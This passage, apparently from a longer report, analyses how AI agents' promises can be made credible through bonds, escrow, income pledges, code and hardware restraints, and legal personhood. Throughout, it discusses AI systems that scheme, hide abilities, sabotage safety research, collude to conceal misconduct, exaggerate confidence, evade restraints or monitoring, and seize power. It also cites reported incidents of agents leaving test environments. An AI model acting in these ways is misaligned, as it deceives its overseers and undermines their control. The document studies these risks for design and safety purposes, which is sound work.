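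The parties also have to decide how long the holder should keep the bond, since a software fault may take months to appear. Suppose the customer could prove half of all breaches after one quarter and 80 percent after a year, with a 5 percent chance of error in either case. If the bond earns full interest, holding it for a year is better, because the bond can be 66.7 instead of 111.1. If it earns nothing and the agent's discount factor is 0.9 a quarter, the year-long bond is still smaller, at 102 instead of 123, but posting it costs an honest agent 38 instead of 18 because the agent waits longer to get it back. An escrow account should therefore pay interest when breaches take a long time to prove.

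A smart contract can take over some of these jobs. It is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, and it can hold money and release it when stated conditions are met. A customer could deposit payment for a task there while the agent deposits a bond. After the agent submits its work, an evaluator whom both sides named in advance sends a verdict to the program, which either pays the agent and returns its bond or refunds the customer and forfeits the bond. The customer's deposit assures the agent that the money exists. It also prevents the agent from taking the payment and disappearing, so the bond has to cover only what the agent could gain in other ways, such as misusing computing power that the customer lent it.

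Deposits of this sort, usually called stakes, work best when a machine can prove the offence. The Ethereum blockchain requires participants who check its transactions to put up a stake, and destroys part of it if they sign two conflicting versions of the record. Anyone can prove this offence from the two signatures, so q is close to 1 and r is close to 0. Most promises about useful work are harder to verify. A program can confirm that software passes a set of tests, but an agent that knows the tests could write software that passes them and fails in use. For such promises, the evaluator is the part most likely to fail, even if the money is held on a blockchain.

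### What an AI would mind losing

A bond deters an AI from breaking a promise only to the extent that the AI values what it would forfeit, so a million dollars is a poor bond if the AI has no use for money.

Computing power is a promising bond because it is useful for almost any goal and whoever runs the machines can easily withhold it. Access to tools, data or customers has the same advantage. But neither will deter an AI that expects to lose access next month anyway, or to own hardware by then. Resources set aside for an AI's goals may be a better bond if it has ambitions beyond its present job. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists some things the AI might want to spend these resources on: a favourite cause, computing time to think about what it values, or running copies of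 itself.

The holder has to find out what the AI cares about, but asking it is risky because an AI that plans to cheat has good reason to exaggerate how much it values something it wouldn't miss. Its real choices would be better evidence. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, by Lukas Finnveden, suggests giving an AI resources to use as it likes, such as computing time, and seeing what it does with them. An AI that repeatedly gives up other things to get more computing time probably values it. But a strategic AI that recognised the purpose of the test could make misleading choices.

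Since AI agents own nothing, most have no obvious way to get their first bond. They could start with small promises and have part of their pay held back. An agent that earns 10 a job and leaves 5 of it in escrow will have 70 after fourteen jobs, enough to outweigh a gain of 50 from breaking a promise. Until then, the customer should trust it with less. A developer could instead give the agent its first deposit. The agent doesn't need to have earned this money, as long as it would get to use it after keeping its word.

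A promisor without property might also offer a secret as a bond. Raub quotes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a kidnapper wants to release a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. If the prisoner confesses to something shameful, the kidnapper can threaten to reveal it, and both are safe. An AI could give a third party evidence of its own past misconduct, to be revealed only if the AI breaks its promise. But this would be bad for the developer, who needs to know about the misconduct at once.

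### Pledging future income

Governments with little cash to deposit sometimes pledge future income instead. An oil exporter, for example, can direct its customers to pay into an account that the lender can reach, usually at a bank abroad. The government agrees to keep a minimum balance there and can spend the rest as long as it makes its loan payments. If it misses one, the lender takes what it is owed from the account. The lender can do this without military force or a court order because the money reaches the account before it reaches the government. Chinese state-owned banks, among others, have lent to governments on such terms.

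The same arrangement could secure an AI agent's promises. Suppose its customers pay 20 a month into an account controlled by an escrow holder, and the agent must leave at least 30 there. Suppose also that an agent that breaks a promise needs two months to persuade its customers to pay elsewhere. The escrow holder can then take 70, the minimum balance plus two months' income. With an 80 percent chance of proving a breach and a 5 percent chance of wrongly penalizing a kept promise, this deters the agent from breaking a promise for a gain of up to 52.5, though it has to keep only 30 in the account. An agent that could redirect its customers within an hour would have little more than the 30 at stake, so the contract should bind the customers as well.

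When a borrower pledges income to a secured lender, other lenders can't collect from that money, and if they don't know about the account, they may lend more than they should. A government in crisis also can't spend the minimum balance when it most needs cash. An agent might similarly have to turn down work because it couldn't pay for computing time while its money was in escrow. Disclosing such accounts would let other promisees see how much of an agent's income is still available to them.

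### Whether the AI can trust the holder

An agent that doesn't expect to get its bond back has no reason to post one, and little reason to behave well after posting it. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the holder will return the bond when it should. Keeping the promise then raises the agent's chance of recovering the bond by 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 percentage points. The bond has to be 111 to offset a temptation of 50, and an honest agent expects to lose 48 of it.

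Humans can promise to pay the AI later instead of asking it for money. If an AI will receive 100 after good behaviour and nothing after a breach, the unpaid 100 works like a bond that humans supplied. Several researchers have proposed deals of this kind with misaligned AIs that cannot yet take power. In return, the AI might show how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research or report security holes. But the AI has no legal right to the money, and its developer controls much of what it sees and remembers.

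The most direct proposal for making the payment believable, Nardo's (2025) *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, relies on people the AI trusts. The AI lists them, and the developer signs an ordinary contract with each. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that AIs work for the developer, an obligation that helps make the contract valid. The developer agrees to pay them if the AI keeps its side of the deal and would spend the money acceptably. Each person also promises the AI that they will spend the payment as it asks. If the developer refuses to pay, they can sue, and they promise to spend any settlement on the AI's behalf too.

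The promise to the AI isn't legally enforceable. The AI has to trust the people it chose and the courts that enforce contracts between humans, but it doesn't need to trust the developer or expect a court to protect an AI. It can also spread the money among people in several countries. If each of ten people is 80 percent likely to keep their word, dividing the money equally among them still gives the AI 80 percent of it on average. But if their decisions are independent, the chance of getting nothing falls from one in five with one person to about one in ten million with ten.

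The people on the list will be tempted to keep the money. In the discussion of Nardo's proposal, one commenter suggested paying it to an escrow agent or a smart contract instead, so that the people on the list would decide only whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The developer would then have to put up the money at the start, which makes the promise more credible but also more expensive. Nardo came to think that most of the credibility would come from the character of the people involved, and less from legal and cryptographic devices.

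Stastny and colleagues prefer a foundation whose trustees would represent the interests of AIs that make deals, within the law and without endangering humanity. The developer would donate money to the foundation for a particular AI. The foundation would keep most of it invested until society was stable and investigators had better tools for finding out whether the AI had ever sabotaged its work. The developer would need to keep the AI's weights and records of its actions for that investigation. Current law isn't designed to bind trustees to a misaligned AI, so Stastny and colleagues also stress choosing trustees who care about the job.

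A foundation can outlive any person, and later generations of AIs could read about how it treated earlier ones. But the long delay makes the payment worth much less to an impatient AI. With a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, 100 payable in five years is worth 12 today, while at 0.99 it is worth 82. Stastny and colleagues note that humans can offer more to make up for doubts about whether they will pay, up to the point where the offer becomes hard to believe.

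A more basic problem for both schemes is that the AI may not believe the contract or the foundation exists. Developers regularly test AIs in invented situations, so an AI that is offered payment could reasonably suspect another test. Nardo has no clever solution, but thinks the problem is smaller for an AI that works freely on the internet than for one whose every input the developer filters. It is easy to fake an email from a trusted person but harder to fake a video call. But an AI with more freedom to check the developer's claims is also harder for the developer to monitor.

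Finnveden proposes that developers adopt rules about when they will tell AIs the truth. The rules could still allow most tests that use invented scenarios, but not tests that involve fake deals. Developers could also choose an "honesty string", a fixed sequence of characters, and never lie to an AI in a conversation that contains it. They would publish the string so that AIs learned it during training, and would normally remove it from outsiders' messages. Finally, developers could promise to compensate any AI that gave something up to help humans, especially if it had been deceived. For example, if an AI gave something up because of a false story, the developer would later try to give it something it valued at least as much.

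The honesty string seems the most practical of these ideas, because it would interfere with little other research. But a developer that used it to deceive an AI even once would give later AIs good reason to ignore it. For the promise of compensation to work, an AI must trust humans to investigate its case and pay it in the distant future, so the promise can do little for an AI that doubts whether humans keep such promises.

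Some people object to such deals altogether. Stephen Fowler, commenting on Nardo's proposal, worries that they could leave prominent researchers feeling obliged to an AI and give a manipulative system more ways to influence society. This seems a stronger objection to Nardo's list of individuals than to a foundation with a public charter. It is also a reason to let trustees refuse harmful requests, though any power to refuse makes the AI a little less certain of being paid.

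### Smaller promises and a better order

Splitting a promise into smaller ones is often easier than finding a larger bond. In the original example, a company lends an agent computing power in return for software in three months, and the agent could gain 100 by using all of the power for something else. With the same chances of proof and error as before, the bond would have to be 133. If the company instead provides the power in ten instalments, and releases each one only after checking the work from the last, the agent can gain only 10 before the company stops, so a bond of 13.3 is enough.

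Checking the work ten times costs more than checking it once. Instalments also work badly if the software is useless until it is finished. After nine instalments, the agent could demand extra payment for the last piece, and the company might have to agree or lose everything it had spent. The company can protect itself by arranging the work so that each piece is useful without the next, or by requiring the agent to hand over its unfinished code with each instalment so that someone else could complete it.

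If the agent performs first, it needs no bond. The company promises to pay afterwards, so the agent has to trust the company. As a rule, the party that is easier to hold to its word should perform second. Today that is usually the company, since it has assets and a court can order it to pay an agent's owner or another human representative. If the agent needs computing power to begin, the company could provide a small amount upfront at its own risk and let the agent earn the rest as it works.

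Performing first is more dangerous for an AI when it is offering information. An AI that reveals its own misalignment can't take the revelation back, and its developer might then retrain it and pay nothing. Stastny and colleagues point out that the AI will also forget the negotiation by default, while the humans keep whatever they learned. They recommend that the developer promise compensation for this risk.

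These problems are smaller in deals that both sides can complete within hours. For instance, an AI might demonstrate that it had been hiding an ability and see evidence of its payment before the conversation ended. Stastny and colleagues favour immediate payouts when an AI can show at once that a deal has improved its behaviour, partly because each payout adds to humans' record of keeping such promises. Nardo would happily donate $100 to a malaria charity at an AI's request as part of a test. Quick payment suits impatient AIs and leaves the developer less time to change its mind.

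An AI may be able to misuse a payment that it can use immediately, which is why Nardo would not give AIs control of large resources until the danger of a takeover had passed. Small payments now and larger ones later would be a sensible compromise. But some of the most valuable promises, such as never sabotaging safety research, cover years of conduct. For these, humans have to delay payment or find some other way to hold the AI to its word.

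### When the bond is too small or within reach

A bond can't be larger than what the AI owns or what humans are willing to set aside for it. That is usually enough for a commercial promise, but it may be far too little for a promise not to seize power. A commenter on Nardo's scheme argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would always gain far more by breaking the deal than by keeping it. Nardo replied that the scheme is for AIs without a decisive advantage over humans. Stastny and colleagues similarly focus on early systems with no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. If such an AI valued complete control at 10,000 units, it would value its chance of success at no more than 100, and a payment could plausibly outweigh that. At a 50 percent chance, the payment would have to be worth more than 5,000.

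Delayed payment also gives the AI an interest in humans remaining in control, because they will be paying it. But this works only if the AI can't take the money itself. Suppose it has an even chance of recovering whatever it forfeits, perhaps by breaking into the account or deceiving the evaluator. A bond then deters it only half as well, so offsetting a temptation of 50 takes a bond of 133 instead of 66.7. If the AI is certain to recover the bond, no amount is enough.

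The holder can make it harder for the AI to take back the bond by dividing it among several institutions and requiring more than one person to approve a transfer. When a state posts a bond, keeping the account abroad is often enough protection, because the state's police have no power there. But an AI skilled at hacking or persuasion might reach an account in any country. A bond that is safe when the AI posts it may be within its reach a year later, so the holder has to judge what the AI will be able to do when the promise falls due.

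## Restraints that remove the ability to break a promise

A bond deters an AI only when the AI would lose more by forfeiting it than it would gain by cheating. A structural restraint takes away the opportunity to cheat, so it can work even on an AI that owns nothing. For example, a customer who lends an agent computing power could demand a bond of 100. The customer could instead set up the machines to run only the promised job, which would make a breach impossible, or at least difficult.

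Suppose the agent could gain 100 by misusing the machines but has only a 5 percent chance of getting around the restriction. The temptation g is then 5 instead of 100, so even a small bond would outweigh it.

### A king who could no longer act alone

England changed how its government borrowed after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use the episode to compare two ways a ruler can make promises credible. A ruler can build a record of keeping them or accept rules that leave no room to break them. North and Weingast find that a good record has very seldom been enough, because sooner or later a war or a shortage of money makes default too tempting.

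The earlier Stuart kings could easily break their promises to lenders. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year ended, he paid the interest but kept the principal, and he paid nothing more for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624 and did not repay the loan until 1628. The courts offered lenders little protection because the king could dismiss judges who ruled against him.

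After 1688 the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament assigned a new tax to each long-term loan, so the king did not decide each year whether to pay the interest. From 1694 the Bank of England managed the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the king without Parliament's consent. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 (2–3 percent of national income) to nearly £17 million in 1697 (about 40 percent), and it was £54 million by 1720. The government paid 14 percent interest on its first large long-term loan in 1693, 6 to 8 percent by the end of the 1690s, and 3 percent in the 1730s.

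William gained from these limits on his power, because Parliament gave him enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France. An AI might accept a restraint for a similar reason, since people will lend more to an agent that can't run off with the loan.

Economists disagree about how much the new constitution helped Britain borrow. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars, and moved together with Dutch rates. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that the amount of lending is a better test. Lenders who distrust a government mainly lend it less, because a higher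 rate would give it more reason to default. By Cox's figures, England had no long-term funded debt until 1693 and £29.6 million of it by 1715. War increased the government's need for money, but the Stuarts had also needed money and nobody had volunteered to lend to them long-term. Cox's reply is convincing about the growth in lending but does less to explain the low rates of the 1730s, which may be due as much to peace and falling rates elsewhere.

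Who holds a veto also matters. Most members of Parliament were landowners, and Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, points out that they could have gained from a default because it would have let them cut taxes on land. The government's creditors were safe mainly when they belonged to a strong coalition, the Whig party, and interest rates varied with the party in control. In France, supporters of one 1715 proposal for limited government wanted it so that the state could repudiate its debts. Likewise, a veto over an AI's actions protects a promisee only if its holder would lose from a breach.

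Cox adds that nobody can veto a default when the money has run out. If the tax assigned to a loan brings in too little, someone has to approve a new tax, and either the king or Parliament can cause a default by refusing. On Cox's account, Parliament instead gained a veto over new borrowing. A veto can stop a promisor from acting, but it can't make it perform. A customer who must approve every payment can keep an agent from spending the money on itself, but can't make the agent write the software.

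### Costly signals and foreclosure guarantees

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They distinguish costly signals, which convey intentions or change incentives by imposing a cost, from foreclosure guarantees, which make the feared action extremely difficult or impossible.

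Costly signals work badly when breaking a promise would bring an enormous gain. A state that planned to dominate its rivals would pay almost any price to be left alone until it was strong enough. Its rivals therefore learn nothing about its intentions from money it spends at the start, since an aggressive state has even more reason to spend it than a peaceful one. A later penalty has to exceed everything the state could gain by attacking, and a sum that looks vast today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer.

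The same difficulty arises when an AI makes the promise. If the AI becomes more capable and its temptation to break the promise grows from 100 to 10,000, a bond of 150 no longer deters it, but a restriction that it can't get round still holds. But Patell and Guest consider such guarantees very hard to provide. Rivals would need evidence that every powerful AI system they knew about was safe and that the United States had no secret ones. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

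A state has to restrain itself, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to the strongest measures today. An AI is easier to restrain, because people can do it without the AI's consent if they control its machines and accounts. The promisee then has to trust whoever maintains the restraint. Patell and Guest mention locks that prevent individual officers from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation. These locks do not restrain the military as a whole, which can authorise a launch. Similarly, a lock on an AI agent does little to restrain the company that can unlock it.

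They also discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon would have to determine whether an attack had happened, and either side might try to fool it. A missile that disables itself over foreign territory needs only to track its own location. Restraints on AI agents are also more reliable when they depend on simple facts, such as the size of a payment or the date, than when someone has to judge whether the agent is acting in good faith.

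### Locks on an agent's money and machines

A spending key is a secret code that authorises payments from an account. The account's owner can keep a master key and give the agent a limited one that might allow payments totalling up to 20 a day to three named suppliers for thirty days. The agent can then misspend at most 600, or 40 if someone notices and cancels the key within two days. Only the holder of the master key can raise the limit. The promisee can read the limits and see any change to them if the account is a smart contract on a public blockchain, but needs confirmation from the bank if it is an ordinary bank account.

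The key limits whom the agent can pay, but not what the agent does with its purchases. An agent could buy computing power from an approved supplier and use it for something else. An expiry date helps because the agent must keep returning to someone who can refuse to renew the key. Parliament did much the same to William, at first granting him the customs revenue for only six months at a time. Cox estimates that Parliament could cut off about 69 percent of William's income, compared with 7 percent of James II's.

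For larger payments, the owner can require a second signature, so that someone else must approve each payment the agent proposes. Whoever sets the account's rules can remove this requirement, so a cautious promisee will ask for a say over the rules as well as the power to sign. Suppose the second signer catches 90 percent of improper requests. One attempt to take 100 is then worth only 10 to the agent on average. But if the agent can try ten times without consequences, it has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A refused request should therefore suspend the agent's access until someone investigates.

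The second signer also needs information that does not come from the agent. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) analyse AI agents that report their confidence in an action and may proceed if it is high enough. If an agent needs to report 90 percent but has only an 80 percent chance of success, it must exaggerate by 0.1. Training that penalises the square of any misstatement gives a penalty of 0.01, so the agent will exaggerate whenever permission to act is worth more than that. Lovén and colleagues prove that when some tasks are beyond an agent's reliable ability, it can't be as helpful as possible, perfectly honest about its confidence and free to act alone on everything all at once. One remedy they identify is to separate the roles, which could mean asking someone other than the agent to assess the risk.

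Splitting control among several holders protects against a single careless or dishonest one. Suppose five people each hold part of the key to a store of money or computing power, and any three of them can release it. If the agent has a 10 percent chance of deceiving each holder, and the chances are independent, it has less than a 1 percent chance of deceiving three or more. But if all five screen requests with the same AI model, a message that deceives one holder may deceive the others, and the agent's chance could return to 10 percent. The promisee can usually check how many signatures an account requires, but will find it harder to check that five different people hold the keys and would act independently.

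AI systems may be a poor choice of holders. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, cite reports of incidents in which some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to get information for other agents. Agents that help one another this way might also approve one another's payments.

Limited keys, second signatures and split control can block an action but can't carry one out. If a promise requires action, the promisor has to delegate it to a separate system. Suppose an AI promises a lender a tenth of its income for five years. Instead of an escrow holder, a simple program could receive the AI's income and send a tenth to the lender and the rest to the AI, so the AI doesn't choose whether to pay. The lender can read the program and watch the money arrive. As with any pledge of income, the AI might have its customers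 send their payments elsewhere, and it might also be able to replace the program. A program that nobody can change is safer from the AI, but nobody can correct its mistakes.

### Leskelä's list of commitment devices

Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, includes automatic devices and delegation in a broader taxonomy of ways in which AI systems might make commitments to one another:

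- **Transparent design.** An AI's internal workings are clear enough for others to check what it will do.
- **A central arbitrator.** A far more capable system, perhaps one that several AIs built together, examines an AI and vouches for its intentions.
- **Networks of trust.** If A trusts B and B trusts C, then B can pass assurances between A and C.
- **Automatic devices.** A simple mechanism responds to events in a predictable way, without further decisions by the AI.
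- **Delegation.** The AI appoints an agent with different incentives. A company's owners might reward a manager for staying in the market regardless of profit, which makes the manager's threat to fight a new competitor more believable.
- **Repeated dealings and punishment.** The AI keeps its word to protect its reputation or avoid a penalty.

Leskelä finds potentially serious drawbacks in all of them. An arbitrator might cost more to run than the deals it made possible were worth. A delegate as complicated as the AI that appointed it would be no easier to trust. Automatic devices are easy to understand but better suited to threats than to detailed trade agreements. They also add no credibility unless the other side knows about them. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a system that could launch nuclear retaliation on sensor readings alone, but told outsiders little about it.

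Leskelä hardly discusses promises to humans. A very capable system would probably be harder for humans to inspect than for another AI. But humans currently own the machines and bank accounts, so automatic devices and delegation look more practical for them than any method that depends on understanding the AI's mind.

### Promises in readable code

Two computer programs can read each other before they act. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) shows that this can make cooperation worthwhile even when the players meet only once and nobody can punish them afterwards. The two partners in Farrell and Rabin's example face this kind of cooperation problem, called a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack, but one who slacks while the other works gets 8.

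Now suppose each partner must submit a program that chooses for them, and each program can read the other's text. One partner submits a program that works hard if the other program is identical to it and slacks otherwise. If the second partner submits the same program, both get 7. With any other program, the second partner gets at most 6, because the first program slacks. So when both submit this program, neither can gain by switching to another. The temptation g was 8 − 7 = 1 and is now 6 − 7 = −1.

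Tennenholtz proves that similar programs can support any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to minimize their payoff. But two programs that always slack are also an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, because one extra space in the text would make two otherwise identical programs slack. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) discusses sturdier alternatives, including programs that reason about what the other program will do instead of comparing texts. In one version that Duclaux and colleagues analyse, a program cooperates only if it can find a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, so other programs can't exploit it.

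Two copies of this program will cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each is waiting for proof about the other. Call the statement that they cooperate P. Each copy's code guarantees that if it finds a proof of P, it will cooperate, which makes P true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, and both copies will find it.

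A neural network's weights cannot give the same assurance. Tennenholtz's program is a single rule, and anyone who reads it knows what it will do. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can prove from them that it will keep a particular promise in every situation. Leskelä notes that after years of work, researchers still mostly could not explain how a small worm's 302 neurons produce its behaviour. Researchers can partly inspect what an AI model has learned to value, but this gives them evidence of how it will act rather than proof.

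Comparing weights can show whether two agents run the same model. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its memory, the tools it can use and often some randomness. Two agents with identical weights may treat a customer differently if one is told to put its owner's profit first. For a human promisee, it is more practical to let the network do the work and have a short, readable program control the money, because the human can check the program without understanding the network.

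Readable code could also help AI systems cooperate against people. Duclaux and colleagues extend the theory to programs that have only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information made more cooperation possible. They consider this dangerous when humans rely on AIs to check one another, because two AIs that can verify each other's promises might credibly agree to hide each other's misconduct.

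### Proving which program is running

Reading a program is useless if the promisor then runs a different one. Tennenholtz assumes that a shared computer runs the programs the players submitted. If the promisor controls the computer, the promisee needs other evidence of which program is running, which some processors can provide through attestation.

The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the processor. When the processor loads a program, it calculates a fingerprint, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character of the program. The promisee sends the processor a random number, and the processor signs it together with the fingerprint. The promisee uses the manufacturer's public records to check that the signature came from a genuine processor, then checks that the fingerprint matches the program it expected. The random number shows that the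 answer is new, because a recording of an old answer would contain a different number.

Attestation works well with the short payment programs described above, because the promisee can read the program and confirm that it is running. It can also cover a model's weights and instructions, which would help a customer who fears that the developer will retrain the agent after it has made a promise. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so testing the original model isn't enough. For a promise that lasts three months, the customer should repeat the check throughout.

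However, a fingerprint identifies the weights without showing how the model will behave. The customer also has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the processor. Researchers have extracted signing keys from commercial processors, and anyone with such a key can forge the answers. The company that hosts the AI has physical access to the machine, so a customer may have as much reason to worry about the host as about the AI.

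More ambitious hardware could enforce rules as well as report what is running. Patell and Guest discuss proposals for processors that would prevent AI systems from having certain dangerous capabilities, but they cite a 2025 estimate that the technology might take several years to develop.

### Unforeseen actions, copies and stronger systems

A restraint covers only the actions that someone thought to restrict. An agent that can't transfer money might give away valuable data, or persuade a person to make the transfer. Patell and Guest raise the same problem about preventing AI systems from developing weapons. A system that refuses to design them could still make scientific discoveries that other people turn into weapons, and banning all such research would also prevent much useful work.

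A restraint also binds only the system it is applied to. Suppose an agent promises not to bid against a customer in an auction, and the customer blocks the agent's account. An identical copy with another account can still bid. Attestation would not help, because it shows only what one machine is running. The customer would need the auction house to exclude every copy, which requires a way to recognise them.

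A restrained AI could also help build an unrestrained successor. Patell and Guest suggest requiring each system to refuse to help create any successor that lacks the same guarantee. They expect this to be extremely difficult to do reliably over many generations. It could also be dangerous, because people might be unable to correct a system designed to preserve its own rules.

Finally, restraints weaken as AI systems become more capable. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of getting around a restriction and would gain 100 by doing so. Its expected gain is 1. If a later version has a 30 percent chance and could gain 1,000, its expected gain is 300, and the same restriction now needs a large bond or some other deterrent behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had left their test environments, and OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring. A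 promisee should therefore ask how a restraint performed against the most capable systems available, and have it retested whenever the developer upgrades the agent.

A restraint also works better if someone can respond when the promisor tests it. North and Weingast believe English kings obeyed the new rules partly because their opponents had already dethroned Charles I and James II. Cox thinks Parliament's control of the king's income mattered more. On either account, the rules held because Parliament could punish the king for ignoring them. A host has similar power over an agent only while the agent rents its machines.

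## What legal personhood would add

Companies rarely lock up a supplier's money or restrict its machines before doing business with it, because they can take the supplier to court if it fails to deliver. An AI agent can't offer its customers that protection, because the law treats it as somebody's property. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, observes that a corporation's right to be sued is the power to make a promise. A borrower who could never be sued, for example, would find few people willing to lend.

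Salib and Goldstein note that most US states let children cancel their contracts. The rule protects children from foolish bargains, but it also makes their promises less credible, so a shop has good reason not to sell a child a bicycle on credit. Governments that borrow abroad commonly waive their immunity from lawsuits to avoid the same problem.

Legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, would let an AI make promises that a court could enforce against it. Legal persons don't need minds, since corporations qualify and New Zealand gave personhood to the Whanganui River in 2017. Leibo and colleagues describe personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that legislators can assign separately, so an AI could be liable for its debts without having the right to vote.

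### A name, a fund and something to lose

A customer who wants to sue needs a defendant. Maritime law lets creditors sue a ship, because its owner may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. A court can hold the ship in port and, if nobody comes forward to pay, sell it. Leibo and colleagues suggest similar treatment for an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. A court could seize the agent's working capital or "arrest" its software. The capital is probably the better target, since other copies of the software may keep running after a court seizes one.

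The defendant also needs property that its creditors can count on. Arbel and colleagues cite *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000), in which Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman explain how company law separates a firm's assets from its owners'. Suppose an agent manages 100 for an owner who has nothing else and owes 300 to other people. The agent breaks a promise to a customer, and a court awards the customer 80. If the 100 belongs to the owner, everyone with a claim shares it in proportion to what they are owed, and the customer gets about 21. If it belongs to a separate company, that company's creditors are paid first, so the customer gets the full 80 and doesn't need to investigate the owner's other debts before making the deal.

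Creditors lose this security if someone else can seize the fund. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of Portugal, where the Inquisition confiscated the property of the merchants it arrested. Foreigners who had lent to those merchants could not recover their money, and others became reluctant to trade with Portugal. An AI's customers would have similar reason to worry if the developer could empty the AI's account at any time.

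Property also gives the AI something to lose, if the AI values it. In the original example, the agent could gain 100 by misusing a company's computing power, and without a bond it stood to lose only 90 in future dealings. Suppose it now owns property worth 100 and the company has a 75 percent chance of collecting damages of 80. The expected sanction s is 60, so the agent stands to lose 150 in total, which is more than it could gain, and its promise is credible. Courts could also match the penalty to the offence, imposing a small fine for late delivery but punishing fraud with a ban from some kinds of business.

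### The Roman peculium

A fund can support promises even when the person managing it has no legal standing. Under Roman law, enslaved people could not own anything or be a party to an ordinary lawsuit, but many ran shops and workshops using a *peculium*, a fund that their master legally owned but let them manage. A customer with an unpaid claim could sue the master, usually only up to the value of the fund, so masters could profit from a business while limiting their losses.

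Suppose the fund was worth 100, and the enslaved manager owed 90 to a customer and 30 to the master. The master could normally deduct the 30 first, which left the customer with 70. If the master had knowingly let the manager trade with the fund, the master and the customer shared it in proportion to what each was owed, and the customer got 75. If the master had authorised the particular deal, the customer could claim the full 90 from the master.

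The manager often had a personal reason to protect the fund, since many masters let enslaved people buy their freedom with their savings. But the master could legally take the money back at any time. If the master withdrew money to cheat creditors, courts counted it as still part of the fund.

A company could make a similar arrangement for an AI agent under existing law. It could give the agent a fund of 100 and agree to answer for the agent's promises up to that amount. Customers would want the Roman safeguards too, especially a rule that the company can't pay itself first. But the fund would influence the agent's behaviour only if the agent expected to benefit from keeping it.

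### How contracts could make peace worthwhile

Salib and Goldstein want to go further and let AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. Their main reason is that trade could make both sides unwilling to fight. In the game described earlier, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

A simpler reform would forbid people to delete an AI or change its goals, but Salib and Goldstein find this too fragile. Suppose that under such a law, an AI that worked for humans got 1,500 and humans got 3,500. The AI would rather work than fight a war worth only 1,000 to it, and humans would rather put it to work than leave it alone and get 3,000. But if the total were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both sides, because giving the AI more than 1,000 would leave humans with less than 3,000.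 Humans would also be tempted to repeal the protection, since the AI's gains from it would come at their expense.

A mutual contract not to attack wouldn't solve the problem either. If the AI broke the contract and won, there might be no court left to hear the case and nobody left to bring it. If humans broke it and won, they would have destroyed the only party that could sue them.

A contract to exchange computing power for a vaccine is small enough for a court to enforce. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a sale. Without courts, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other side does. If a court can make a cheater pay damages and legal costs, each side does better by keeping the bargain.

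| | Neither side performs | One side performs and the other cheats | Both sides perform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without courts | 1 each | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the other | 3 each |
| With courts | 1 each | 2 each | 3 each |

Each side gains only 3 from a trade, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, while trade can be repeated, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that a long series of small, enforceable contracts can keep the two sides from attacking each other, which a single contract not to attack cannot do.

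The argument requires humans to have something the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein think this could remain true even if AIs became better than humans at every task. They compare the AI to a lawyer who could do her own taxes in half an hour but would lose $500 of paid work. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes an hour. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and use all its chips for work it valued more. But this works only if people don't need the resource the AI is short of. An AI short of energy might prefer to take the energy that keeps people alive.

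Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between groups of humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have had less religious violence recently. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the argument more plausible, but the groups studied were of roughly equal ability, and neither could hope to take everything the other owned.

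### How patient the AI has to be

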